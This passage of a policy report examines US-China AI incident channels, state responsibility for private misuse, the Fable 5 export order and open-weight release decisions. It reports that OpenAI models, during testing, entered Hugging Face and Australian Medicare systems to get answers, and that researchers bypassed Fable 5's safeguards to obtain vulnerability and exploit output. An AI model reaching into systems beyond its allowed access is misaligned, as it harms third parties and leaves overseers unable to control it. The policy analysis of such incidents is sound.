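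The developer would also have had less reason to come forward, since a confession could bring American sanctions and trouble with its own regulators. If it kept quiet, Beijing might have issued an honest but worthless denial. Even with a confession, Washington would have had to decide whether to believe it, because a government that had ordered the intrusion could also blame a runaway model. The only way to tell an accident from a cover story would have been to check the records of the test against what the victim saw.

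The reverse case is easier to imagine because the models were American. If they had searched a Chinese company's systems for their answers, Beijing would have seen an intrusion by a firm with a Pentagon contract.

During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack, but China would have had more reason to suspect one if the model had entered a Chinese system.

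Both cases involved models running on their developer's own systems, where somebody kept records and could switch the models off. They show that a private accident can look like an attack, but they are the easier kind to explain. If someone had lost control of a downloaded model doing the same task, there might have been no company to come forward.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China began to set up a channel for such incidents two months after the Hugging Face intrusion. In May, they had discussed a protocol to keep private bad actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On September 20, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for the two countries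 to tell each other about AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, adds that China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

After Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, each government published its own account. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25, and Xinhua published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. The passages on AI are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and cover the incident channel in a single sentence. In the Chinese text, the two countries agree to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

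The American text, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says "SI" instead of "AI", short for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. The two terms may mean the same thing. But if American officials came to use "SI" only for the most advanced systems, Beijing could count an attack with an older downloaded model as an "AI incident" when Washington did not consider it an "SI incident".

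The texts also differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". In a separate account of the visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). This general aim could include misuse by private groups, but it does not set a rule for using the channel.

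The September texts recorded an intention to build a line, and nothing suggests that one was already working. A week later, on October 3, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington was going to propose.

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to have a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. He warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority among the subjects.

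Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit of November 18 and 19. The main AI result made public concerned military decisions, not the channel. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 Lima promise, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It could make a hasty response to an ambiguous incident less likely, if the person involved has the time and authority to question the software. But neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

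The leaders' public positions were further apart. In Shenzhen, Trump argued that rules on AI might hold back innovation, whereas Xi wanted people to stay in charge of AI, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). An incident channel can work despite that disagreement because it does not require either country to regulate its companies a particular way. But it would work better if both countries required companies to report incidents, because a government can only pass on warnings it has received.

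It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but a conversation between presidents is not the same as a working session between officials who understand AI systems.

### What the two texts leave open

The day after the announcement, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents were reportable, or how either government should respond to an alert. The September texts also do not create a duty to reply.

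The threshold is hard to set. If it is too high, the governments will not discuss small incidents that look like preparations for something larger, and if it is too low, they will send each other a stream of notices about ordinary crime. In the invented example, 64 of 100 serious intrusions would raise some suspicion of the rival. Officials might call only about attacks on hospitals, power grids or military systems, but that rule would have excluded the Hugging Face intrusion.

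Staffing matters because the first message may be about something a diplomat can't interpret. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, a technical failure could look like an attack even after someone has called to explain it.

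The texts do not say which government should report an incident involving an open-weight model. In EconoTimes's paraphrase, Bessent spoke of either government notifying the other about a serious incident involving "its" models. It is easy to say whose model GPT-5.6 Sol was, but harder to say whose GLM-5.3 would be if a criminal in a third country modified it and used it against an American port. If a model belongs to the country where its developer is based, China would have to warn about an attack it had no way of seeing. If it belongs to whoever is running it, neither government would have anything to report, and the United States would have to call Beijing to ask, though neither text says Beijing would have to answer.

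There is a case for leaving some of this vague, because precise terms take time to negotiate and a government might refuse to join if it feared that each notice would count as an admission of guilt. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. But officials will have to agree on definitions at some point, and doing so will be harder during an incident.

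### The Soviet precedent

Washington and Moscow faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. Their 1963 hotline replaced some very slow ways of communicating. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his embassy's telegrams depended on a messenger going straight to the Western Union office without stopping to chat with a girl (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The hotline connected the two governments but did not establish when they should use it.

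In the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, signed on September 30, 1971, each government promised to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Each had to do the same if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. Each also had to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

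The word "unexplained" meant that a government could report an incident while it was still investigating who had caused it. In June 1985, the two governments reached a further understanding that they would use the hotline to consult about nuclear incidents involving terrorists. By then they had accepted that a private group might cause a crisis between them.

Ruhl proposed in 2024 that the United States and China sign an AI version of the 1971 agreement. It could include advance notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI, much as the original included notice of missile launches. Such notice would help with large projects under a government's control. It would have done little about the Hugging Face intrusion, because an observer who knew that OpenAI had trained a new model would still not have known that the model had escaped.

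The 1971 agreement also depended on facts about nuclear weapons that don't apply to downloaded models. It required the government whose weapon was involved to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. That assumes the weapon has an owner who can find it, and that no copies exist. A developer can shut down a hosted model that has escaped from a test, provided it has not copied itself elsewhere, but nobody can shut down every copy of a model whose weights have been published.

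In other unexplained nuclear incidents, even this agreement allowed each government to ask the other for information but did not expressly require an answer. Washington and Moscow seem to have relied on their shared fear of nuclear war to ensure a reply. Ruhl notes that most crisis messages remain classified, so it is difficult to judge how well this worked.

### Calls that nobody answered

The two publicly known crisis lines between the United States and China have a poor record. The countries set up a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and added the Defense Telephone Link, for their militaries, in 2008.

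| Year | Event | What happened on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade | China does not answer calls on the hotline |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | China does not answer calls on the hotline |
| 2020 | China fears a surprise American attack | The US military's top officer reportedly uses the defense link to reassure his counterpart |
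| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | China leaves the defense link dormant and cancels related military talks |
| 2023 | A Chinese balloon flies over the United States | China leaves the defense link dormant |

The accounts of 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023 come from Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, and Ruhl describes the 2020 call. In that call, General Mark Milley said he would call ahead of time if the United States were going to attack. He could have said this whether or not it was true, so the words alone should have changed little. If the call did help, it may have been because it came from a known counterpart when China was already looking for signs of an attack.

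China didn't use the line in 1999, when it was the victim and the Americans were calling to explain themselves, or in 2023, when the balloon was Chinese and the Americans wanted an explanation. Its silence was therefore not evidence of guilt. If China treated an AI incident channel the same way, an unanswered call would leave Washington's suspicion unchanged, at 25 percent in the example. American officials who had forgotten this record might mistake the silence for an admission of guilt.

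The defense link is also slow. Karson and Koh say a call requires 48 hours' notice, and they think an AI incident could require a much faster response. Ruhl argues that China's record is a reason to work harder on hotlines, because the habit of using them has to develop before a crisis. The record also supports a more pessimistic reading, that Beijing finds refusing to talk a useful way to show anger and will keep doing so.

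### A design that might do better

Between the May summit and the September agreement, Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, provisionally proposed a dedicated line for urgent, factual information about AI incidents, with technical experts at both ends. Under one option, the US State Department would run the American end with help from CAISI, the government's AI testing center. China's foreign ministry would run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. The State Department already runs the American end of a similar center for nuclear notices.

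| | 1971 agreement and 1985 understanding | September 2026 channel | Karson and Koh's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice | A possible nuclear detonation or a disturbance of warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war | "Incidents", with no public definition | A sudden event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response |
| Duty to warn | Immediate | None stated | None; notices are voluntary |
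| Duty to answer | None expressly stated | None stated | None |
| Private actors | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
| Who handles messages | The two governments, through the 1963 hotline | Not announced | Civilian agencies with technical staff |

Several parts of the design respond to the hotline record. Regular exchanges outside emergencies would keep the staff in practice and make silence more noticeable. Civilian agencies would run the line because military contacts are often the first to be disrupted in a political dispute. The two governments would discuss dangers they share, including misuse by private groups, malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties, so that neither would feel it was doing the other a favor.

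Civilian control offers only limited protection. After Pelosi's visit in 2022, China also suspended climate talks and cooperation against illegal drugs, though these were civilian matters in which both countries had an interest. The September agreement partly hedges against this with a separate plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, describing such working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability more durable than a personal relationship between two leaders. That would be a real gain, since Bessent described US-China relations as resting on the relationship between Trump and Xi, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

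Karson and Koh's definition of an incident seems too narrow to address the risk that one government misreads what happened. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's models without an urgent, large-scale response, and OpenAI found no sign that the model in the Australian system had reached patients' records, so neither case would clearly qualify. But an intrusion that does little damage can look like the start of an attack, and it is easiest to explain before the other government has begun to respond. A lower threshold for incidents that cross a border would cover such cases. The proposal's three tiers for deciding when and how to use the line could leave room for such minor notices.

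Excluding attribution is harder to defend. Karson and Koh want the channel to avoid arguments about who was responsible and to leave clearly hostile acts by states to other mechanisms. This makes practical sense, because a line used for accusations might not survive the first one. But at the time of the first call, nobody may know whether the incident was a hostile act by a state. If officials must rule that out before using the line, they can't use it when it would help most. The 1971 rule avoided this problem by covering unexplained incidents.

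The distinction between reporting facts and attributing an incident might not matter much in practice. If China reported that one of its companies' models had left its test environment, gave the time and the addresses of the servers involved, and confirmed that the company had shut the model down, the United States could compare this with its own records. Washington would then have most of what it needed to judge whether the incident was an accident, even though China had accused nobody.

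With a voluntary channel, calls may also go unanswered. A binding duty to reply might not have made China pick up in 1999 or 2001, and demanding one could give Beijing a reason to ask for concessions. More modestly, states could promise to acknowledge any message within an hour or so, even if only to say that they had begun investigating. An acknowledgment would not show that the state was innocent, but a missed deadline would be easier to interpret than silence on a line with no rules.

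Karson and Koh admit that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, but argue for starting on the channel anyway because waiting for those systems to improve could take too long. That is reasonable for accidents at large developers, since there are few of them and they already deal with regulators. The channel helps much less when the incident involves a downloaded model, because the government may only be able to say honestly that it does not know who is using the copy. The other side can give that answer some credit only if the government can also show that it is looking for the user and would act if it found them.

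## Promises to stop private misuse at home

A government that doesn't know who is using a downloaded model can still promise to look for the user and act on what it finds. Unlike a declaration about what its armed forces will not do, this promise covers people who don't take the government's orders and may be hiding from it. A government can fail to keep the promise despite trying, or it can ignore the promise and blame criminals. The promise reassures a rival only if the rival can tell honest failure from bad faith.

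### When a private act becomes a state's problem

International law presumes that private people act for themselves. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a private act counts as the state's if the person was acting on its instructions or under its "direction or control". The International Court of Justice had set a high standard for control in 1986. It found that the United States had broken the law by arming and training the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that the contras' abuses did not count as American acts because the United States had not controlled the operations in which they occurred.

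This makes the legal category much narrower than the political idea of a proxy, which includes groups that a government merely pays or tolerates. A government that funds a hacking group and lets it choose its own targets could be responsible for the funding but not for each attack.

A state can also be at fault for failing to act. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible. Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about the minefield, and it had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

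The judges added that control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge. But since a victim can't investigate inside another country, it may rely on indirect evidence, provided the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. Such proof was possible for a minefield below a row of lookout posts, but it would be much harder for a rented server, which looks the same from outside whatever is running on it.

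Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop activity on its territory from seriously harming other states. Governments disagree about whether this duty already binds them in cyberspace. In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a voluntary version, under which states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for "internationally wrongful acts" carried out by computer. Read literally, the phrase excludes ordinary crime, because only states commit internationally wrongful acts.

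A second group of experts made the norm more practical in 2021. The group expected a state that knew of an attack to take reasonable steps within its capacity, but not to monitor everything on its networks. The victim should notify the state the attack seems to come from, and that state should acknowledge the notice, though receiving it does not make the state guilty.

### The company and the criminal

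In the earlier example, a criminal in a third country modifies Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and uses it against an American port. Publishing the weights would be China's own act only if the government had instructed or directed the company to do it, and a general policy of encouraging open models is far from enough. Even if publication were China's act, it would break no settled rule of international law. The attack on the port would be China's act only if China had directed the criminal.

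The country where the criminal works has a duty to stop the attack once its government knows about it, and the country where the rented servers are may have the same duty. Almost none of the attack involves China's territory.

If the criminal uses a hosted model such as Claude, much of the work may take place on servers in the United States, and an American company may have records of it. The legal argument that Washington must act is then much stronger once someone warns it. Oddly, this gives a government a heavier continuing duty if its companies keep control of their models than if they release the weights. For weapons of mass destruction, Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to keep the means out of private hands, but no equivalent rule covers model weights.

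### What each side said in May 2026

American officials seemed to want something like that missing rule when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May. In an interview transcript published by CNBC (2026) on May 14, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Lawder reported the same day that officials feared criminals or terrorists might use Anthropic's Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system. Bessent said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and doubted the talks would have happened if China had been ahead.

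Neither government repeated this aim in its published account of the summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and two new trade bodies, but does not mention AI. On May 19, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI. His statement, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), does not mention criminals, terrorists or other private users. The evidence for the plan to keep models from non-state actors was therefore one American official's description of it.

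The plan also had two practical weaknesses. First, Bessent told CNBC that everything American companies were doing with the government was voluntary, so he was offering to share a practice that Washington did not yet require. Second, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that China's models are almost all open. A protocol on access would therefore have restricted mainly American products.

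By November, Bessent was putting less weight on China's help. After the Shenzhen summit, he said the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne.

### Chan's proposals and what they would give away

In the essay on non-state actors, Chan has made the most specific public proposals for joint action against private misuse. Chan suggests adopting common safeguards for AI models, sharing information about people who try to misuse them, and setting up an emergency line much like the incident channel.

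The safeguards would limit what models may help with in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. They are meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a criminal refused by an American model tries a Chinese one, or the reverse. The information exchanged could include what people attempted, sample prompts and outputs, patterns of behavior, probable aims, and the individuals or groups involved. Chan says Washington and Beijing have shared information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before, to a limited degree.

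The possible abuses in this table are inferences from the kinds of information Chan lists. Chan does not work out what a rival could do with that information.

| What one government hands over | What it could reveal | How a rival could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A list of tasks that models should refuse | Which capabilities the government fears most | Exempt its own agencies, or press to add political speech to the list |
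| Tests and thresholds for refusal | Where the safeguards stop working | Train its own hackers to stay just below the threshold |
| Prompts and outputs from real cases | How the company spotted the user, and perhaps who the victim was | Reuse a successful attack method |
| Names and account details | Informants, intercepted messages, or the private activity of innocent users | Warn or recruit a useful criminal, or hunt a dissident |

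The first row is the safest to share, because both governments could publish a list of forbidden tasks without revealing much to each other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China's own AI safety framework already lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse. Tests are more sensitive. A June 2026 executive order requires American agencies to keep their cyber benchmark for frontier models classified, partly because the thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations.

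Names are the most dangerous information to share, and also what police need most. If the CIA learned a hacker's identity by intercepting messages, giving Beijing the name might reveal the interception. A government could also use a request as a pretext, for example by calling an exiled journalist a cybercriminal and asking for account records to find them. Washington could similarly use Chinese records to identify security researchers with ties to the Chinese state.

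Governments could reduce these risks by giving companies the addresses of attacking servers or samples of malicious code, which the companies can block without knowing who is behind them. This protects sources and users better, but the attacker isn't caught.

The other participants in the dialogue mostly accept Chan's approach. Qi Haotian suggests starting small, with both countries adopting basic safeguards on chemical and biological outputs in parallel. O'Hanlon thinks sharing information on known dangerous actors makes sense, but doubts it will be enough while the major powers use their technology against each other. MacCarthy and Schonander want no bargaining even in the first stage, so that neither country's safeguards depend on the other's. Their version is easier to start but offers less reassurance, because neither government would promise the other anything.

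All these proposals would work better for hosted models, because they rely on safeguards and records that a developer loses once it publishes the weights.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A month after Bessent described the companies' cooperation as voluntary, the US government showed how much control it could take. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted organizations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. On June 12, the company received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

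Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore cut off both models for everyone, Americans included.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order, which the government has never published. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export control law as the probable legal basis. The law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never before used one to cut off all foreigners.

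Most of what is known about the reason for the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same exploit code. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that the administration was instead responding to a hack linked to China. Nothing in Anthropic's statements supports this.

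The company then worked with the government on a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding work. On June 26, the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to export either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1. Two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government was still restricting Mythos 5 to approved American users. Legally, this contradicts Lutnick's letter, but Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other organizations should get access.

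A government can stop worldwide use of a hosted model within hours, demand a repair and allow access again once it is satisfied. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, the government could have made American websites remove the files, but copies downloaded in the first three days would have stayed in use. The new classifier would not have covered those copies, because it runs on Anthropic's servers. The order also did not affect Kimi K2.7, which could do the same task.

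The order's value as reassurance is mixed. Beijing could confirm the shutdown by checking that accounts had stopped working, and the order was costly enough to American business to be more than a gesture. But it cut off users because of their nationality rather than how they used the models. Read literally, it would have let an American criminal keep using the models while shutting out a Chinese hospital, and Beijing could reasonably have seen it as one more export control. Cutting off anyone who misused the models, whatever their nationality, would have been better evidence that Washington was trying to protect other countries.

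The order also means that after June 2026 the United States could hardly tell a rival that it had no power to stop an attack running on an American company's servers.

### Ransomware and the Russian arrests

The United States had already tried to get a rival to control its own criminals. In May 2021, the Russian-speaking ransomware group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the East Coast's fuel. Joe Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with criminals on its territory. The Corfu Channel case rested on essentially the same argument.

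At a summit in Geneva that June, Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack, and they agreed that their experts would hold talks. In July, another group, REvil, attacked the software company Kaseya and up to 1,500 businesses that depended on its products. Biden then told Putin by telephone that he expected Russia to act whenever the United States gave it enough information.

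The United States then gave Russia information about particular criminals. In September 2021, a senior FBI official said there was no sign of a Russian crackdown. On January 14, 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, raided 25 addresses, detained 14 suspected members of REvil and said it had acted at the Americans' request. A US official said one of those detained was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

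Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the talks collapsed. Moscow said Washington had closed the channel. Russian courts eventually sentenced eight of the suspects for payment fraud and malware offenses, but not for the attacks on Colonial or Kaseya. Four went free the day they were sentenced in 2025 because they had already spent years in detention.

The arrests showed that Russia could find members of a major ransomware group when it chose to, but not why it waited. The delay may have reflected limited ability, if the FSB needed the American information and some months to use it. Or Moscow may have put off the arrests so that it could offer them as a favor during the crisis over Ukraine. A US official said at the time that Washington did not connect the arrests with Ukraine, but would not speak for the Kremlin's motives. In either case, the cooperation depended on the wider relationship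 between the two governments, and it ended when they had most reason to fear each other.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

China made a narrower promise in September 2015, when the United States was threatening sanctions over the theft of business secrets. Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal secrets to benefit its companies. The words "knowingly support" extended the promise to proxies. The governments also agreed to answer requests for help against malicious cyber activity from their territory.

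For a time, the theft seemed to fall sharply. The security company FireEye studied 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected were based in China, and in June 2016 it reported that the number of break-ins had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. This is unusually good evidence for a confidence-building measure because an outside company counted the break-ins, though it could count only those it detected.

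The timing weakens the case that the pledge caused the decline. FireEye's figures began falling in mid-2014, about a year before Obama and Xi agreed to it. In May 2014, the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which would have made it riskier for officers to sell stolen secrets on the side. Some hackers may simply have become more careful. The pledge could have reinforced a decline already under way, but its effect can't be separated from the others using FireEye's count.

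Compliance was never complete. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge, starting the day after it. By November 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying publicly that China was well outside the terms of the agreement. The following month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long campaign of theft from companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The men worked for a private company in Tianjin, and prosecutors said they acted in association with China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security.

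The Tianjin case raises the same question as the ransomware talks. If American prosecutors were right, the hackers were proxies and China had broken its promise. China denied this. The prosecutors had evidence of ties to the ministry, but a rival without such evidence would have seen only a private company.

Arrests don't prove that a state is keeping its promise to stop private misuse. In December 2015, China said it had arrested people for stealing the personnel records of millions of US government employees, and called the theft an ordinary crime. American officials, who suspected Chinese intelligence, had no way to tell whether those arrested were guilty.

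### Telling inability from unwillingness

A government that fails to stop an attack may not know about it, may lack the skill or legal power to act, or may want the attack to continue. A rival can't tell which from inaction alone, but it can narrow the explanations by ruling out ignorance and inability.

A detailed tip with an offer of help is useful even if the other government ignores it, because inaction then helps show whether that government is unwilling to act or willing but unable. Suppose, using invented figures, that Washington initially thinks the two equally likely. If it sends a vague complaint, an unable government would act 20 percent of the time and an unwilling one 10 percent, so inaction raises the probability of unwillingness only from 50 percent to 53. If Washington instead sends a server's address, usable evidence and an offer of technical help, an unable government would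 act 80 percent of the time and an unwilling one 20 percent, so inaction raises the probability of unwillingness to 80 percent.

However, better tips reveal more about how the sender got them, so a government could begin with a case it wouldn't mind losing, such as a server that a private security company has already described publicly.

A rival can also look at how a government responds when the victims are its own citizens. Many Russian-speaking ransomware groups wrote their programs to shut down on computers set to Russian, which suggests they expected the police to pursue them for attacks on Russians. A government that regularly catches people who attack its own banks can't convincingly claim that it is unable to catch the same people when they attack foreign banks.

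It also matters whom a government arrests. A hostile government loses almost nothing by giving up a few minor criminals, but it would lose a great deal by giving up skilled hackers who work for its intelligence service. Giving up those hackers is a costly signal in the earlier sense, but it is rare, and a benign government with no such hackers can't send it.

Even powerful countries are sometimes unable to act. According to the Asia Society's analysis, neither the United States nor China has an institution that combines the expertise to evaluate frontier models with the authority to act on the results. CAISI, which has the most testing experience in the US government, can't block a release, and China has no clearly empowered body for judging the risks of frontier models. A slow answer to a technical warning could therefore mean that officials are still arguing about whose job it is. If slow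 answers continued for several years despite offers of help, they would begin to look deliberate.

When a model's weights are public, a request to stop its misuse has to be one that the government can meet. Washington would learn nothing about Beijing's intentions by asking it to take back GLM-5.3, because an honest Chinese government and a hostile one would both fail. Washington would learn much more by asking Beijing to shut down a rented server in Shanghai that is running an altered copy, or to question the person paying for it.

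## Agreements on which model weights to release

Governments cannot take back published weights, so their last chance to act is before their companies publish. Two governments could therefore try to reassure each other about releases by sharing which models are about to come out, testing them together, or agreeing that some should stay closed. Such an agreement would directly address harm by non-state actors, which promises about military programs do nothing to reduce.

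### Why open weights might suit rivals

Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models are an unusually good place for the United States and China to start cooperating. A rival can check claims about an open model just by downloading the files, while checking claims about a closed one requires trusting the developer or getting special access to its systems. In the United States, CAISI has already tested DeepSeek's models, and a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks.

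Loke and Casper also think the two governments want similar things. Both see open models as good for their economies, and a disaster caused by an open model could turn the public in both countries against such models. Loke and Casper propose a technical working group that would meet regularly and might later write common standards for high-risk open models. Eventually, the group could help the governments agree on red lines, or limits on capability and risk, for closed models too.

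Publishing a model's weights gives foreign governments the access they need to test it. But the US government can't download a Chinese model any earlier than a criminal can. A tester who finds a dangerous skill in it can warn people to prepare, but it is too late to stop the release. Developers sometimes offer a model on their own servers before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, and foreign governments can test it then, but developers are not obliged to do this.

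Testing also reveals nothing about models that a developer or government keeps to itself. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, point out that Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but held back Qwen 3 Max. A government that fears an attack by its rival's armed forces will worry most about the unpublished models. Loke and Casper's argument is strongest when the government fears criminals instead, because the published models then matter most.

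Even then, a test covers the model as its developer published it, and users change models. Well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it, and standard tests may not detect this, according to Özcan and colleagues. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model run code and act on its own. A model that looks harmless in a test today could do more with a better harness next year, so a test result is closer to a minimum than to a full account of what the model can do.

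### Whom withholding delays

The value of an agreement to withhold models depends on who has to wait and for how long. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a simple mathematical model of this delay. When a developer keeps a capable AI model closed, people who are shut out look for a substitute that is good enough for what they want to do. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant yearly rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years.

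If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its overall rate of getting one is the sum of the rates for each route. For example, sophisticated adversaries might get a substitute through theft at a rate of 0.10, through distillation or resold access at 0.25, and from another country's open release at 0.60. These three rates are invented, but their total of 0.95 is the rate Commey uses for this group.

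The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth q to that group, publishing the model today adds, on average, this much to what the group has at that date:

q × e^(−λt).

The rest of q is capability that the group would probably have found elsewhere.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Added at six months | Added at one year | Added at two years |
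|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 12.6 months | 0.62q | 0.39q | 0.15q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 0.70q | 0.50q | 0.25q |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Very long | Nearly q | Nearly q | Nearly q |

Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminal groups, can steal, copy or buy a substitute for a withheld model. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't, so withholding a model may delay defenders more than the adversaries it is aimed at. Withholding does stop nearly all opportunists, who are attackers with few resources who would use a capable model only if it were easy to get.

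Whether to publish depends on these figures and on how much harm or good each group would do with the same capability. Suppose q is the same for everyone and a unit of capability lets adversaries do as much harm as it lets defenders prevent. If we count only those two groups, publishing looks worthwhile after a year, because defenders gain 0.50 units and adversaries gain 0.39. But opportunists gain a full unit, so publishing does more harm than good if a unit does more than about 11 percent as much harm in their hands as in the adversaries'. The calculation also leaves out the drawback that the weights can never be recalled.

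Adversaries and defenders may also differ in how much use they get from a model. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model. Publishing it still helps adversaries slightly more than defenders, 0.68 against 0.61.

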